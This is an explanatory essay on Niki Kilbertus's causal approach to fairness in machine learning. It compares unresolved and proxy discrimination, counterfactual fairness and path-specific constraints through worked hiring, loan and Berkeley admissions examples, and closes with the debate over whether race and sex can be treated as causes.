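# Niki Kilbertus and the debate over causal definitions of fairness

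## Why Kilbertus turned from statistical to causal criteria

Niki Kilbertus is a machine-learning researcher who leads the Reliable AI group at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, and is a professor at the Technical University of Munich. He did his doctorate at the University of Cambridge from 2016 to 2020, and in 2024 the German national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, gave him its prize for young scientists for work on ethical machine learning, according to Helmholtz Munich's profile *Dr. Prof. Niki Kilbertus*. In the first paper of his doctorate, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) set out to describe discrimination by algorithms in terms of cause and effect. They wanted researchers to argue about how the data came about instead of searching for a single correct fairness formula.

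The debate concerns programs that a bank, an employer or a court trains on past records to predict something about people. The true outcome, Y, might be whether a borrower repaid a loan. The features, X, are the information given to the program, such as income. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which discrimination is prohibited. The score, R, is the program's output. Leaving A out of the inputs does not prevent discrimination, because a program can often infer A from other features, such as a person's name.

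### Statistical criteria and the impasse they led to

The simplest formal test is demographic parity, which requires the score to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal acceptance rates: P(R = 1 | A = 0) = P(R = 1 | A = 1). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro repeated two earlier objections to demographic parity. A bank can pass the test by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, the test rules out even a perfect prediction of who will repay.

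Their own proposal was equalized odds, which requires the score to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions it comes to two equations:

P(R = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(R = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Under equalized odds, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same must hold for applicants who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion, so it rewards accuracy, and it penalises a program that works well only for the majority.

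Equalized odds did not settle the matter, because other reasonable criteria conflict with it. In his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had received worse scores than white ones. The company behind the tool pointed out that its scores met a different criterion, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. Both criteria were defensible, and no one could tell from the data which one mattered.

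All of these criteria are statistical. They depend only on the joint distribution of A, X, Y and R, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Kilbertus calls them "observational". Hardt and colleagues had deliberately restricted themselves to a narrower class, tests on A, Y and R alone, because outsiders often cannot see how a score works and because going further would have required assumptions about individual features, which they wished to avoid. But their paper contained two invented cases that seemed to differ in fairness and that no such test could tell apart. Hardt then joined Kilbertus as a co-author of the 2017 paper, which starts from those two cases and relies on the kind of assumption that the 2016 paper had avoided.

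### The Berkeley admissions case in causal terms

The standard example of misleading statistics comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, its graduate division admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the decisions by department and found that the gap disappeared. Four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The most lenient of the six admitted 62% of 825 men and 82% of 108 women, while the strictest admitted 6% of 373 men and 7% of 341 women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

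Demographic parity fails for the university as a whole and roughly holds within departments. Choosing between the two comparisons takes some view of how the numbers arose, and a causal graph is a way of writing that view down. It is a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly influence which, with no cycles. The usual graph for Berkeley has three nodes: sex (A), department choice (X) and the admission decision (R). An arrow runs from A to X, because men and women chose differently, and another from X to R, because some departments are harder to enter. The charge of discrimination concerns a third arrow, straight from A to R. (Critics dispute whether sex can be a node in such a graph at all.)

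The arrows summarize structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term for all other influences. Here the equations are X = f(A, N<sub>X</sub>) and R = g(A, X, N<sub>R</sub>), where N<sub>X</sub> and N<sub>R</sub> are the error terms. They make it possible to ask two kinds of question that cannot be answered from a table of admissions.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which removes the arrows into it. Under do(X = history), every applicant applies to history, whatever they would have chosen. This differs from looking at the people who did choose history, who may differ from the rest in ways that also affect admission. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person, with the same error terms, if one variable had been different. Computing it means working out from the actual result what the person's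 error terms could have been, changing the variable, and running the equations again.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model in which men and women are admitted at equal rates even though sex directly affects every decision. Each applicant has a hidden fair coin toss, and sex, department and coin together determine the decision. With the department held constant, changing an applicant's sex always reverses the result. Because the coin is fair, every department still admits half its men and half its women, and would do so even if someone assigned sexes and departments by intervention. Only the counterfactual question of how the same applicant would have fared had their sex been different reveals the effect.

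Kilbertus and colleagues begin from the reading of the Berkeley case by Judea Pearl, a philosopher and computer scientist, who treated it as a question about the direct arrow from A to R. If nothing unrecorded influences both department choice and admission, a clear gap between men and women within a department is evidence of a direct effect. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that there is no direct effect, as the coin model shows. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel at the time that a factor such as an applicant's state of residence might affect both department choice and admission, in which case comparisons within departments can mislead.

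Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such hidden common causes and tested an inequality that the data must satisfy if sex has no direct effect on admission. The figures for the six largest departments almost certainly satisfy it, so they could have arisen without direct discrimination. But data produced with direct discrimination can satisfy the inequality too. Bhadane and colleagues therefore conclude that the fairness of the 1973 admissions is "undecidable" from these data, whereas in the usual account the breakdown by department cleared the university.

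### Resolving variables and unresolved discrimination

Even when the causal graph is correct, someone has to decide which arrows are objectionable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if the protected attribute A influences it in a manner that "we accept as non-discriminatory". In the Berkeley case, department choice is a resolving variable. Sex influences it, but on the usual view a department may still reject people because it has many applicants. In the thesis's hiring example, the law may forbid an employer to discriminate by country of origin, but the employer may reasonably require certain language skills, which depend on where a person grew up.

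This approach follows the 2017 paper's "skeptic viewpoint", in which every route by which the protected attribute reaches the score counts as a problem until a resolving variable justifies it. (The opposite, "benevolent" viewpoint in the paper permits every route except those through listed proxies such as names.) A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a variable blocks the path if it lies between the two ends. Formally, a variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if V is not itself resolving and there is a directed path from A to V that no resolving variable blocks.

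If department choice counts as a resolving variable, it blocks the path in the Berkeley graph that runs from sex through department choice to admission. A direct arrow from sex to admission passes through no other variable, so nothing can block it. If that arrow exists, the decision exhibits unresolved discrimination.

Deciding which influences to "accept" is a moral judgment. In a footnote to the thesis, Kilbertus warns that treating only direct effects as discriminatory is "a strong normative statement". Some departments may have been known for hostility towards women, or had so few women that others did not apply. Discrimination would then operate through department choice, and calling that variable resolving would hide it. He writes that the benign interpretation of the Berkeley figures should make readers uncomfortable. The definition does not prevent a bad choice of resolving variables,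 but it does require whoever makes the choice to state it, which a table of acceptance rates does not.

Two special cases connect the definition to the older criteria. If no variable is resolving, the score R passes only if no directed path leads from A to R, which is a causal analogue of demographic parity. This analogue can hold when demographic parity fails. For example, if a lender's score uses place of birth, and place of birth influences religion, then score and religion will be correlated even though religion has no effect on the score. If the true outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may affect the score only through Y, which is a causal analogue of equalized odds. Kilbertus and colleagues think these causal versions are closer to what people have in mind when they support the statistical ones. Someone who says that race should make no difference to a loan is talking about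 the effect of race, for which statistical independence is a stand-in.

### Two cases that no statistical criterion can separate

The main theorem of the 2017 paper shows that statistical criteria cannot, in general, detect unresolved discrimination on their own. If they could, none of the points above would compel anyone to give them up. The proof uses the two cases from Hardt and colleagues, one about loans and the other about insurance.

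In the loan case, A influences an applicant's income, X1, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, Y. A second feature, X2, is income minus A. In the insurance case, A influences the outcome, Y, directly. Y then affects the applicant's driving record, X2, and X1 is the driving record plus A. Both A and Y take the values 1 and −1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

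| Step | Loan case | Insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is 1 or −1, with equal chance | A is 1 or −1, with equal chance |
| 2 | X1 comes from a bell curve of variance 1, centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and on A − 1 otherwise | Y = 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
| 3 | Y = 1 with probability σ(2·X1), otherwise −1 | X2 comes from a bell curve of variance 1, centred on Y |
| 4 | X2 = X1 − A | X1 = A + X2 |

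These recipes produce identical data. A has the same distribution in both, and so does X1 within each group. In the insurance recipe, about 88% of the group with A = 1 have Y = 1, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Their driving records centre on 1, so their X1 centres on 2. For the other 12%, records centre on −1 and X1 on 0. The loan recipe draws this group's X1 from the same two curves with the same weights. The two distributions also match for the group with A = −1.

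The last thing to compare is the chance of a good outcome for someone whose X1 and A are known. In the loan case, it is σ(2·X1) by construction. In the insurance case, group membership contributes 2A to the log-odds of Y = 1 and the driving record contributes 2·X2. These add up to 2(A + X2) = 2·X1, so the chance is again σ(2·X1). Since X2 also equals X1 − A in both cases, the two cases have the same joint distribution of A, X1, X2 and Y.

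The most accurate score is therefore X1 in both cases, and the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds is X2 in both. In the insurance case, X2 satisfies equalized odds because the driving record depends on A only through Y. It also does so in the loan case because the data are the same.

Two applicants both have X1 = 1 and an 88% chance of a good outcome, but the first has A = 1 and X2 = 0, and the second has A = −1 and X2 = 2. The same numbers can describe applicants for loans or for insurance. If they are applying for loans, they have the same income and the same X1 score, but the equalized-odds score X2 ranks the second above the first because of group membership. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". If they are applying for insurance, the second has the better driving record, and their X1 scores are equal only because the first gets a bonus for group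 membership. That looks like profiling, so X2 seems the fair choice in this case.

The causal definition distinguishes the two cases. Suppose X1 is the resolving variable. In the loan case, A reaches the score X1 only through income, which blocks the path, so the score exhibits no unresolved discrimination. In the insurance case, the information about Y comes from A and X2, so the best predictor is a function of both. A reaches this score directly and also through Y and the driving record. Neither path contains X1, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination. A similar analysis applies to the equalized-odds score if Y is the resolving variable. A reaches X2 only through Y in the insurance case, so Y blocks the path, but in the loan case A reaches X2 without passing through Y.

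Theorem 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues generalizes this result. Even given the joint distribution of A, Y and the features, and a list of resolving variables, no statistical criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate score, or the most accurate score under equalized odds, exhibits unresolved discrimination. The verdict on the insurance score depends on drawing its arrows from A and X2. If X1 still counted as resolving, an insurer that read X1 off a form and used nothing else would satisfy the definition. The definition allows X1 to be labeled resolving, though the label would be hard to defend because group membership is added into X1.

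The word "generally" also needs care, because the theorem rests on two cases built to produce matching data, and they match only by violating a condition called faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if every statistical independence in the data follows from the arrows. In the loan case, arrows lead from A to X2, but A and X2 are independent among people with the same outcome, because A raises X2 through income by exactly the amount that the subtraction takes away. In the insurance case, an arrow leads from A to Y, but among people with the same X1, knowing A does not help predict Y. The two graphs imply different independences, so if faithfulness held in both cases, one could tell them apart from the data.

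Statisticians often assume faithfulness because they regard exact cancellation as a coincidence. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that it is "by no means pathological" and arises naturally when people design predictors. An engineer removes an influence from a score by choosing weights that cancel it, and their own method for removing the influence of proxies works this way. This seems right for scores and for features that somebody has already adjusted, but it is less convincing for raw features that nobody has tuned, such as income or a driving record. Even there, a nearly exact cancellation would be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size, and faithful data narrow the choice only to a family of graphs that imply the same independences. To choose among those graphs, an auditor would still need to know something about how the data arose.

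## Three causal definitions compared on one example

An auditor who knew exactly how the data arose would still have to decide which influences of the protected attribute A to forbid. Three groups of researchers gave different answers in 2017. In March, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* to forbid every influence of A on an individual's prediction. In May, Nabi and Shpitser introduced a method in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* that limits A's influence along chosen paths of the graph. In June, Kilbertus and colleagues defined unresolved discrimination and also gave a definition that forbids only the influence of proxies.

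Kilbertus and colleagues knew of the other two definitions. They call modelling counterfactuals for each individual "a delicate task", since even the effect of race on a whole group is hard to determine. They consider judging every path separately more comprehensive but "tedious in practice", and they expect proxies and resolving variables to cover most cases.

An invented hiring case shows how far the three proposals differ. Applicants belong to group 0 or group 1, which is the value of A. P measures how strongly an applicant's name is associated with group 1, and X is a rating from an interviewer who has seen the name. The structural equations are:

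P = 2A + N<sub>P</sub>

X = A + 3P + N<sub>X</sub>

The error term N<sub>P</sub> covers everything else that shapes the name, such as the parents' taste, and N<sub>X</sub> covers everything else that shapes the rating, such as how well the applicant answered. Both are independent of A and of each other. One applicant has A = 1, N<sub>P</sub> = 0.5 and N<sub>X</sub> = 0.2, which gives P = 2.5 and X = 8.7. The employer wants to turn these figures into a score, R.

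### Proxy discrimination and its removal

From the benevolent viewpoint, A may influence the score in any way that does not pass through a proxy. A score R exhibits no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)),

where Pr stands for probability, because P is now the proxy. If someone assigned names to applicants from outside, the distribution of scores would have to stay the same whichever names they assigned.

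Hiding the name from the program is enough only if the name influences none of the other features. Here it influences the rating, so a score based on X alone would rise by 3 for every unit of P. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore let the score use the name, in order to cancel its influence:

1. Start from a score with adjustable weights, R = λ<sub>P</sub>P + λ<sub>X</sub>X.
2. Set P to p by intervention. The rating becomes X = A + 3p + N<sub>X</sub>.
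3. Substitute this into the score, which gives R = (λ<sub>P</sub> + 3λ<sub>X</sub>)p + λ<sub>X</sub>(A + N<sub>X</sub>).
4. Require that p drop out, so that λ<sub>P</sub> = −3λ<sub>X</sub>.
5. Choose the remaining weight, λ, to predict the outcome as well as possible. The score is R = λ(X − 3P).

With λ = 1, the applicant scores 8.7 − 7.5 = 1.2. If P is 5 instead, the rating rises to 16.2 but the score stays at 1.2. The score still includes A's direct influence on the rating, which is allowed under the benevolent viewpoint.

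If X is regressed on P, the residual still depends causally on P, because A directly influences both variables. Suppose that A is a fair coin toss, with variance 0.25, and that N<sub>P</sub> has variance 1. The variance of P is then 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with A is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The least-squares slope of X on P is 3 + 0.5/2 = 3.25, because applicants with a high P tend to belong to group 1, whose ratings are higher for other reasons too. The residual X − 3.25P falls by 0.25 for every unit of P that someone adds by intervention, so using it as the score still penalises applicants for names with a high P. The residual works if A directly influences only one of the two variables. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the causal slope, for instance by including A in the regression, which requires A in the training data but not in the finished score.

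Removing unresolved discrimination is harder. Keep the same equations, but let the first variable be a language skill, E, that the job requires. E is now a resolving variable, and the employer wants to remove the influence of A that does not pass through it. Kilbertus and colleagues again cut the arrow from A, this time by giving each applicant a random skill level η drawn from the overall distribution of E. A score λ<sub>E</sub>E + λ<sub>X</sub>X then becomes

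R = (λ<sub>E</sub> + 3λ<sub>X</sub>)η + λ<sub>X</sub>A + λ<sub>X</sub>N<sub>X</sub>.

The term λ<sub>X</sub>A has to vanish. If the score cannot use A, nothing can cancel this term, so the employer must set λ<sub>X</sub> to zero. That discards the whole rating, including the parts due to language skill and good answers, neither of which was objectionable. If the score can use A, the employer can subtract A's direct contribution and keep the rest: R = λ<sub>E</sub>E + λ<sub>X</sub>(X − A). A rule that forbids employers to look at the protected attribute would also forbid this correction.

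The repaired score meets a weaker standard than the original definition of unresolved discrimination. That definition concerns paths, and arrows still lead from A to the score, both directly and through X, even though their effects cancel. For proxies, Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish paths from effects by calling the existence of a path "potential" proxy discrimination, but they have no matching pair of terms for unresolved discrimination.

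### Counterfactual fairness

A score is counterfactually fair if an individual's prediction has the same distribution as it would have had if that individual's protected attribute had been different. In the notation of Kusner and colleagues, for every x, a, a′ and r,

Pr(R<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = r | X = x, A = a) = Pr(R<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = r | X = x, A = a).

X stands for all the features, including any proxies, and U for the background variables that A does not influence, such as the error terms. Both sides describe the same person, with features x and attribute a. The right-hand side gives the prediction for that person after A changes to a′.

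The analyst checks a score by fitting the structural equations to data, recovering the person's error terms and rerunning the equations with A changed. For the applicant, the error terms are N<sub>P</sub> = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and N<sub>X</sub> = 8.7 − 1 − 7.5 = 0.2. With A = 0, the name would have been P = 0.5 and the rating X = 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Kilbertus's score, X − 3P, would have been 0.2 instead of 1.2, so it fails counterfactual fairness even though it passes the proxy test.

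A counterfactually fair score can depend only on N<sub>P</sub> and N<sub>X</sub>. One such score is X − 7A, which equals 3N<sub>P</sub> + N<sub>X</sub>. It subtracts A's total effect on the rating, which is 1 directly and 6 through the name. The applicant gets 1.7 whatever the value of A. But this score fails the proxy test, because setting P to 5 raises the applicant's result to 9.2. Within each group, it still rewards applicants whose names sound more like those of group 1. So neither definition implies the other.

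Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. At the weakest, an analyst uses only features that A does not influence, but there may be none. At the second, the analyst assumes a hidden trait behind the features and estimates it for each person. At the strongest, the analyst assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus an error term, then computes the error terms and uses them as inputs, as in the example. Kusner and colleagues tried the second and third approaches on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, test scores and earlier grades. Predictions from all of these had a typical error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. The error was 0.929 for the score based on a hidden trait called "knowledge" and 0.918 for the one based on error terms, so counterfactual fairness reduced accuracy only slightly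 on these data. But the researchers tested the fairness of the ordinary scores by assuming that their own causal model was true, so the experiment could not show whether it was.

Kusner and colleagues also argue against criteria that rely on interventions alone, because effects on individuals can cancel out on average, as in the coin model of the Berkeley case. The same objection applies to proxy discrimination, since names could help some applicants and hurt others while the distribution of scores stayed the same. Kilbertus's definition gives up protection for the individual but needs weaker assumptions. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with data from experiments on every variable.

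### Bounding the effect along chosen paths

Nabi and Shpitser treat only some of A's influence on an outcome as discriminatory. In one of their examples, a construction agency may reject women for failing a strength test, but not for being women or having children. They measure the discriminatory part by comparing the actual situation with one in which A takes a different value only along the discriminatory paths. The simplest case has a single intermediate variable M. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if A were a, while M kept the value it would have had under a′. Comparing its average with that of Y(a′) gives the direct effect of A.

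They then fit a model of the data while keeping this effect small:

maximise L(D; α) subject to ε<sub>l</sub> ≤ g(D) ≤ ε<sub>u</sub>.

L is the likelihood, the probability of the data D under the model with parameters α. The function g estimates the path-specific effect, and ε<sub>l</sub> and ε<sub>u</sub> are the lowest and highest values the analyst allows for it. The fitted model describes a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as the constraint allows.

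New applicants come from the real world, however, so their features may already reflect the discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser use only those features whose distribution the constraint leaves unchanged, and average over the rest. This can make predictions much less accurate. In census data on income, they forbade the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. The loss was smaller in the COMPAS data, where they forbade the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending but allowed its effect through prior convictions. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% when race was left out.

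In the hiring example, averaging over both the name and the rating would leave only A, so everyone in a group would get the same prediction. Nabi and Shpitser also consider constraining only the equation for the outcome, which keeps more of each applicant's information. Applying this to the score R = λ<sub>P</sub>P + λ<sub>X</sub>X makes the comparison simple, because in a linear model the effect along a path is the product of the weights on its arrows. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 2λ<sub>P</sub> to the score through the name alone, 6λ<sub>X</sub> through the name and then the rating, and λ<sub>X</sub> through the rating alone.

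Forbidding the paths through the name requires 2λ<sub>P</sub> + 6λ<sub>X</sub> = 0, so λ<sub>P</sub> = −3λ<sub>X</sub>, which matches Kilbertus's answer. Forbidding only the path that bypasses the name requires λ<sub>X</sub> = 0, so the employer judges applicants only by their names. Forbidding all three paths requires 2λ<sub>P</sub> + 7λ<sub>X</sub> = 0, so the score is a multiple of X − 3.5P. This equals N<sub>X</sub> − 0.5N<sub>P</sub>, so it is counterfactually fair without using A. The table gives the applicant's result for each of these scores and for another score that passes both tests.

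| Score | Equal to | Actual value | With P set to 5 | With A changed to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X − 3P | A + N<sub>X</sub> | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| X − 7A | 3N<sub>P</sub> + N<sub>X</sub> | 1.7 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| X − 3.5P | N<sub>X</sub> − 0.5N<sub>P</sub> | −0.05 | −1.3 | −0.05 |
| X − 3P − A | N<sub>X</sub> | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Among scores that are weighted sums of A, P and X, the only ones that pass both tests are those that depend only on N<sub>X</sub>, which is how well the applicant answered. Choosing paths is the most flexible of the three approaches and can reproduce the other two in this example, but that flexibility leaves the analyst with more moral judgments to defend.

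### Whether counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

N<sub>P</sub> and N<sub>X</sub> are independent of A, so any score built only from them has the same distribution in both groups. Every counterfactually fair score in the example therefore satisfies demographic parity, the simple criterion that the causal definitions were supposed to improve on. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, proved that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity whenever the background variables are independent of A. They also argued for the converse and concluded that the two criteria are "basically" equivalent.

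The independence assumption does not always hold. For example, the lender's score based on place of birth is counterfactually fair with respect to religion but fails demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, makes the same point about features that precede A.

Where independence holds, counterfactual fairness can have the same faults as demographic parity. Bhadane and colleagues show that it implies demographic parity in the Berkeley admissions case if there are no hidden common causes. The university would then fail the test even if sex affected admission only through the choice of department. Kusner and colleagues had addressed this in an appendix, with a version that holds acceptable features such as department choice at their actual values. Bhadane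 and colleagues say that testing that version on the Berkeley data amounts to comparing men and women within departments.

The claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness is more disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter take any score that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as an estimate of a background variable, and define a new score that returns this estimate. In a causal model built this way, changing A does not change the new score, so the score is counterfactually fair. Silva replies that a background variable in a causal model is a claim about what would have happened to a person, and that naming a number after such a variable does not make the claim true.

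The hiring example supports his claim. Suppose that N<sub>P</sub> follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that the employer uses N<sub>P</sub> as the score for group 0 and −N<sub>P</sub> for group 1. The two groups have identical distributions of scores, so demographic parity holds. But the applicant in group 1 with N<sub>P</sub> = 0.5 scores −0.5, and would have scored 0.5 in group 0.

In this example, any weighted sum of A, P and X that satisfies demographic parity is also counterfactually fair. Silva examines a similar linear case and attributes the agreement to a strong causal assumption, that a person's error term would be the same whatever the value of A. Someone who answers well as a member of group 1 might have answered differently as a member of group 0, with a different N<sub>X</sub>. In that case X − 3P − A would still satisfy demographic parity but would no longer be counterfactually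 fair. No experiment could settle which assumption is right, because nobody is observed in both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter say that their theorem is for analysts who have a score but no causal model, and who may build any model they like. Under those conditions the proof works, and it shows that a claim of counterfactual fairness is worth little unless someone has defended the causal model behind it. That is a useful warning, but it does not make the two criteria equivalent. They also report that simple methods, such as rescaling each group's predictions to a common mean and spread, beat three algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. Silva objects that one of the three merely left out the protected attributes, an approach the original paper had rejected.

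Even after the reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeated the claim of equivalence as a reason for not using counterfactual fairness. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against the claim, pointing out that a university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only those women who had faced the fewest barriers.

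Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) describe the relationship more exactly in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They prove that, in their model, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people with the same value of a background variable, such as a student's ability. The employer's reversed score fails this stricter test because two applicants with N<sub>P</sub> = 0.5 get 0.5 or −0.5 depending on their group. The proof relies on a looser notion of a counterfactual than the one above. This looser counterfactual keeps the person's ability but redraws the remaining noise, as if a student did the same coursework on another day.

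Generali Lince and colleagues also ran a simulation in which ability raises the observed feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that enforced ordinary demographic parity removed the gap between the groups entirely, but left a quarter of the uncorrected predictor's counterfactual unfairness. It matched high values of the feature in one group with high values in the other, and so treated the most able members of one group like the least able of the other. Their own method removed both kinds of unfairness but had a larger prediction error. This required knowing each person's ability, which in real data has to be inferred from a causal model.

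## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

All of the definitions above use graphs with arrows leading out of the protected attribute, A, and counterfactual fairness depends on how a person would have fared with a different race or sex. Some critics think that race and sex cannot be treated as causes in this way. If they are right, better data will not help, because the mistake is giving A its own node in the graph.

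### The argument from modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), a philosopher and a legal scholar, make this case in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They begin with modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Analysts rely on it whenever they separate direct from indirect effects. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then compares admissions when all applicants report being male with admissions when all report being female. This isolates one arrow only if sending everyone to mathematics does not change what "female" means to the people reading the applications.

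An analyst who assumes modularity must therefore accept that sex is a trait that exists apart from its effects, as shoe size does, and that it keeps its meaning when those effects change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny both claims. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causes from constituents. A cause comes before its effect, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. Constituents make a thing what it is at a given moment, as two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom make up a water molecule without causing it. Their main example is a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection and papal infallibility. Modularity would allow an analyst to send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass without changing what Catholicism is.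 They accept that an individual Catholic may skip Mass or doubt the pope, but their claim is about the category, which one person's habits do not change.

They say the same about sex. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and decision-makers associate the subject with men. These facts are part of the social meaning of sex. An intervention that evened out the applications would change that meaning, and perhaps how committees treat women. The analyst would then be measuring a different effect from the one the arrow in the original graph represents.

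Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that an analyst who tries to avoid the problem by defining sex as a purely bodily trait also loses the moral complaint against sex discrimination. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and unkind, but the act lacks what makes sex discrimination a special wrong, because earlobes have nothing to do with anyone's standing in society. It would become discrimination if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. On this account, the direct effect of sex on admission is objectionable because of the social pattern that the causal graph represents as indirect effects.

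Their alternative is a diagram of constitutive relations, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. People could then debate which ways of acting on those practices and beliefs are wrong, and ask how the category's meaning would change if one of them changed. They acknowledge that this would still require a moral theory. They describe the idea in words but do not provide a test that an auditor could apply to a score.

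Kohler-Hausmann had already criticised the legal counterpart of this reasoning, under the name "counterfactual causal model of discrimination". In *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) describe the model as a comparison between the complainant's real outcome and the outcome imagined if their protected attribute were different. They agree with Kohler-Hausmann that this model dominates discrimination testing, but they see no better alternative at present.

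Defenders of race and sex as causes have mostly answered the objection that nobody can assign race or sex in an experiment. This objection relies on the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined. Pearl and others reply that practical limits on manipulation are no reason in principle to deny that something is a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count "Race and Sex Are Causes", a 2014 commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, among these replies. The replies answer the slogan but not the argument from modularity, which holds that the imagined change in race or sex makes no sense, even with perfect tools. Pearl had told earlier critics of modularity that a theorist may simply posit the intervention. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that removing a hydrogen atom from water leaves hydroxide, and that the properties of water are no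 guide to how hydroxide behaves.

It seems more promising to ask about the effect of changing a single applicant's department or name. Such a change leaves society's ideas about sex as they were, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that changes of this kind to individuals are conceivable. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out that many discrimination experiments change a signal of race rather than race itself. The argument from modularity is much stronger against questions about a different society, such as how women would fare if as many women as men applied to mathematics.

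### Kilbertus's answer: change the proxy

In their 2017 paper, Kilbertus and colleagues wrote that interventions on gender or race are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", and referred readers to a discussion by the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson. They proposed separating the attribute from its proxies, such as a name, visual features or the language a family speaks at home, and intervening on a proxy instead. They added that records usually contain only imperfect measurements of the attribute.

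In his thesis, Kilbertus illustrates the difficulty with the case of a pregnant woman whose job application an employer rejects. Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened if she had been a man. This could mean that she was born male, or only that the recruiter took her for a man, and it is unclear whether the imagined man is pregnant. If he was born male, his life may have been so different that he can no longer be compared with her. Changing the name on an application avoids these questions. In a well-known American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers applications with randomly chosen names, and those with typically white names got considerably more calls for interviews. Kilbertus notes that this method cannot detect discrimination that applicants faced before they applied.

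In his thesis, Kilbertus cites Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and calls the debate over whether race and sex can be treated as causes crucial for understanding discrimination in general. He describes the problem as one of "ontological stability", meaning that people can agree precisely enough on what a word refers to. Electric charge is highly stable. "The health of institutions" is less so, but he thinks economists can still treat it as a cause of national income. He calls stability "a serious concern" for race and gender, and in his concluding chapter he leaves the search for stable concepts to future work across several disciplines.

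The move to proxies achieves more than this modest conclusion suggests. In the hiring example, the test for proxy discrimination changes only the applicant's name, P. The analyst needs A to estimate how much names affect ratings, but doesn't have to imagine an applicant with a different A. The estimate would be the same if A were merely a label for two groups, provided that within each group names were unrelated to the other influences on the rating.

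Other parts of the 2017 framework still treat the protected attribute, A, as a cause. Proxies are descendants of A in the graph, unresolved discrimination runs along paths from A, and the procedure for removing it relies on interventions on A. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that if no arrow leads into A, intervening on A gives the same result as comparing the groups in the data. That makes the calculation possible, but it does not explain what changing someone's race would mean.

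Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection would also apply to the proxy test, since they remark that talk of proxies, and most interpretations of experiments with fictitious applicants, repeat the same mistake. They do not develop the point, but their earlobe example suggests the argument that employers react to a name because of everything they associate with a race, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of race on its own. This objection affects the interpretation of the experiments more than the finding that employers called fewer people with certain names. Explaining why this is racial discrimination, and not a dislike of certain sounds, requires an account of what race means in that society. Kilbertus's definition contains no such account and relies on whoever labels the name a proxy.

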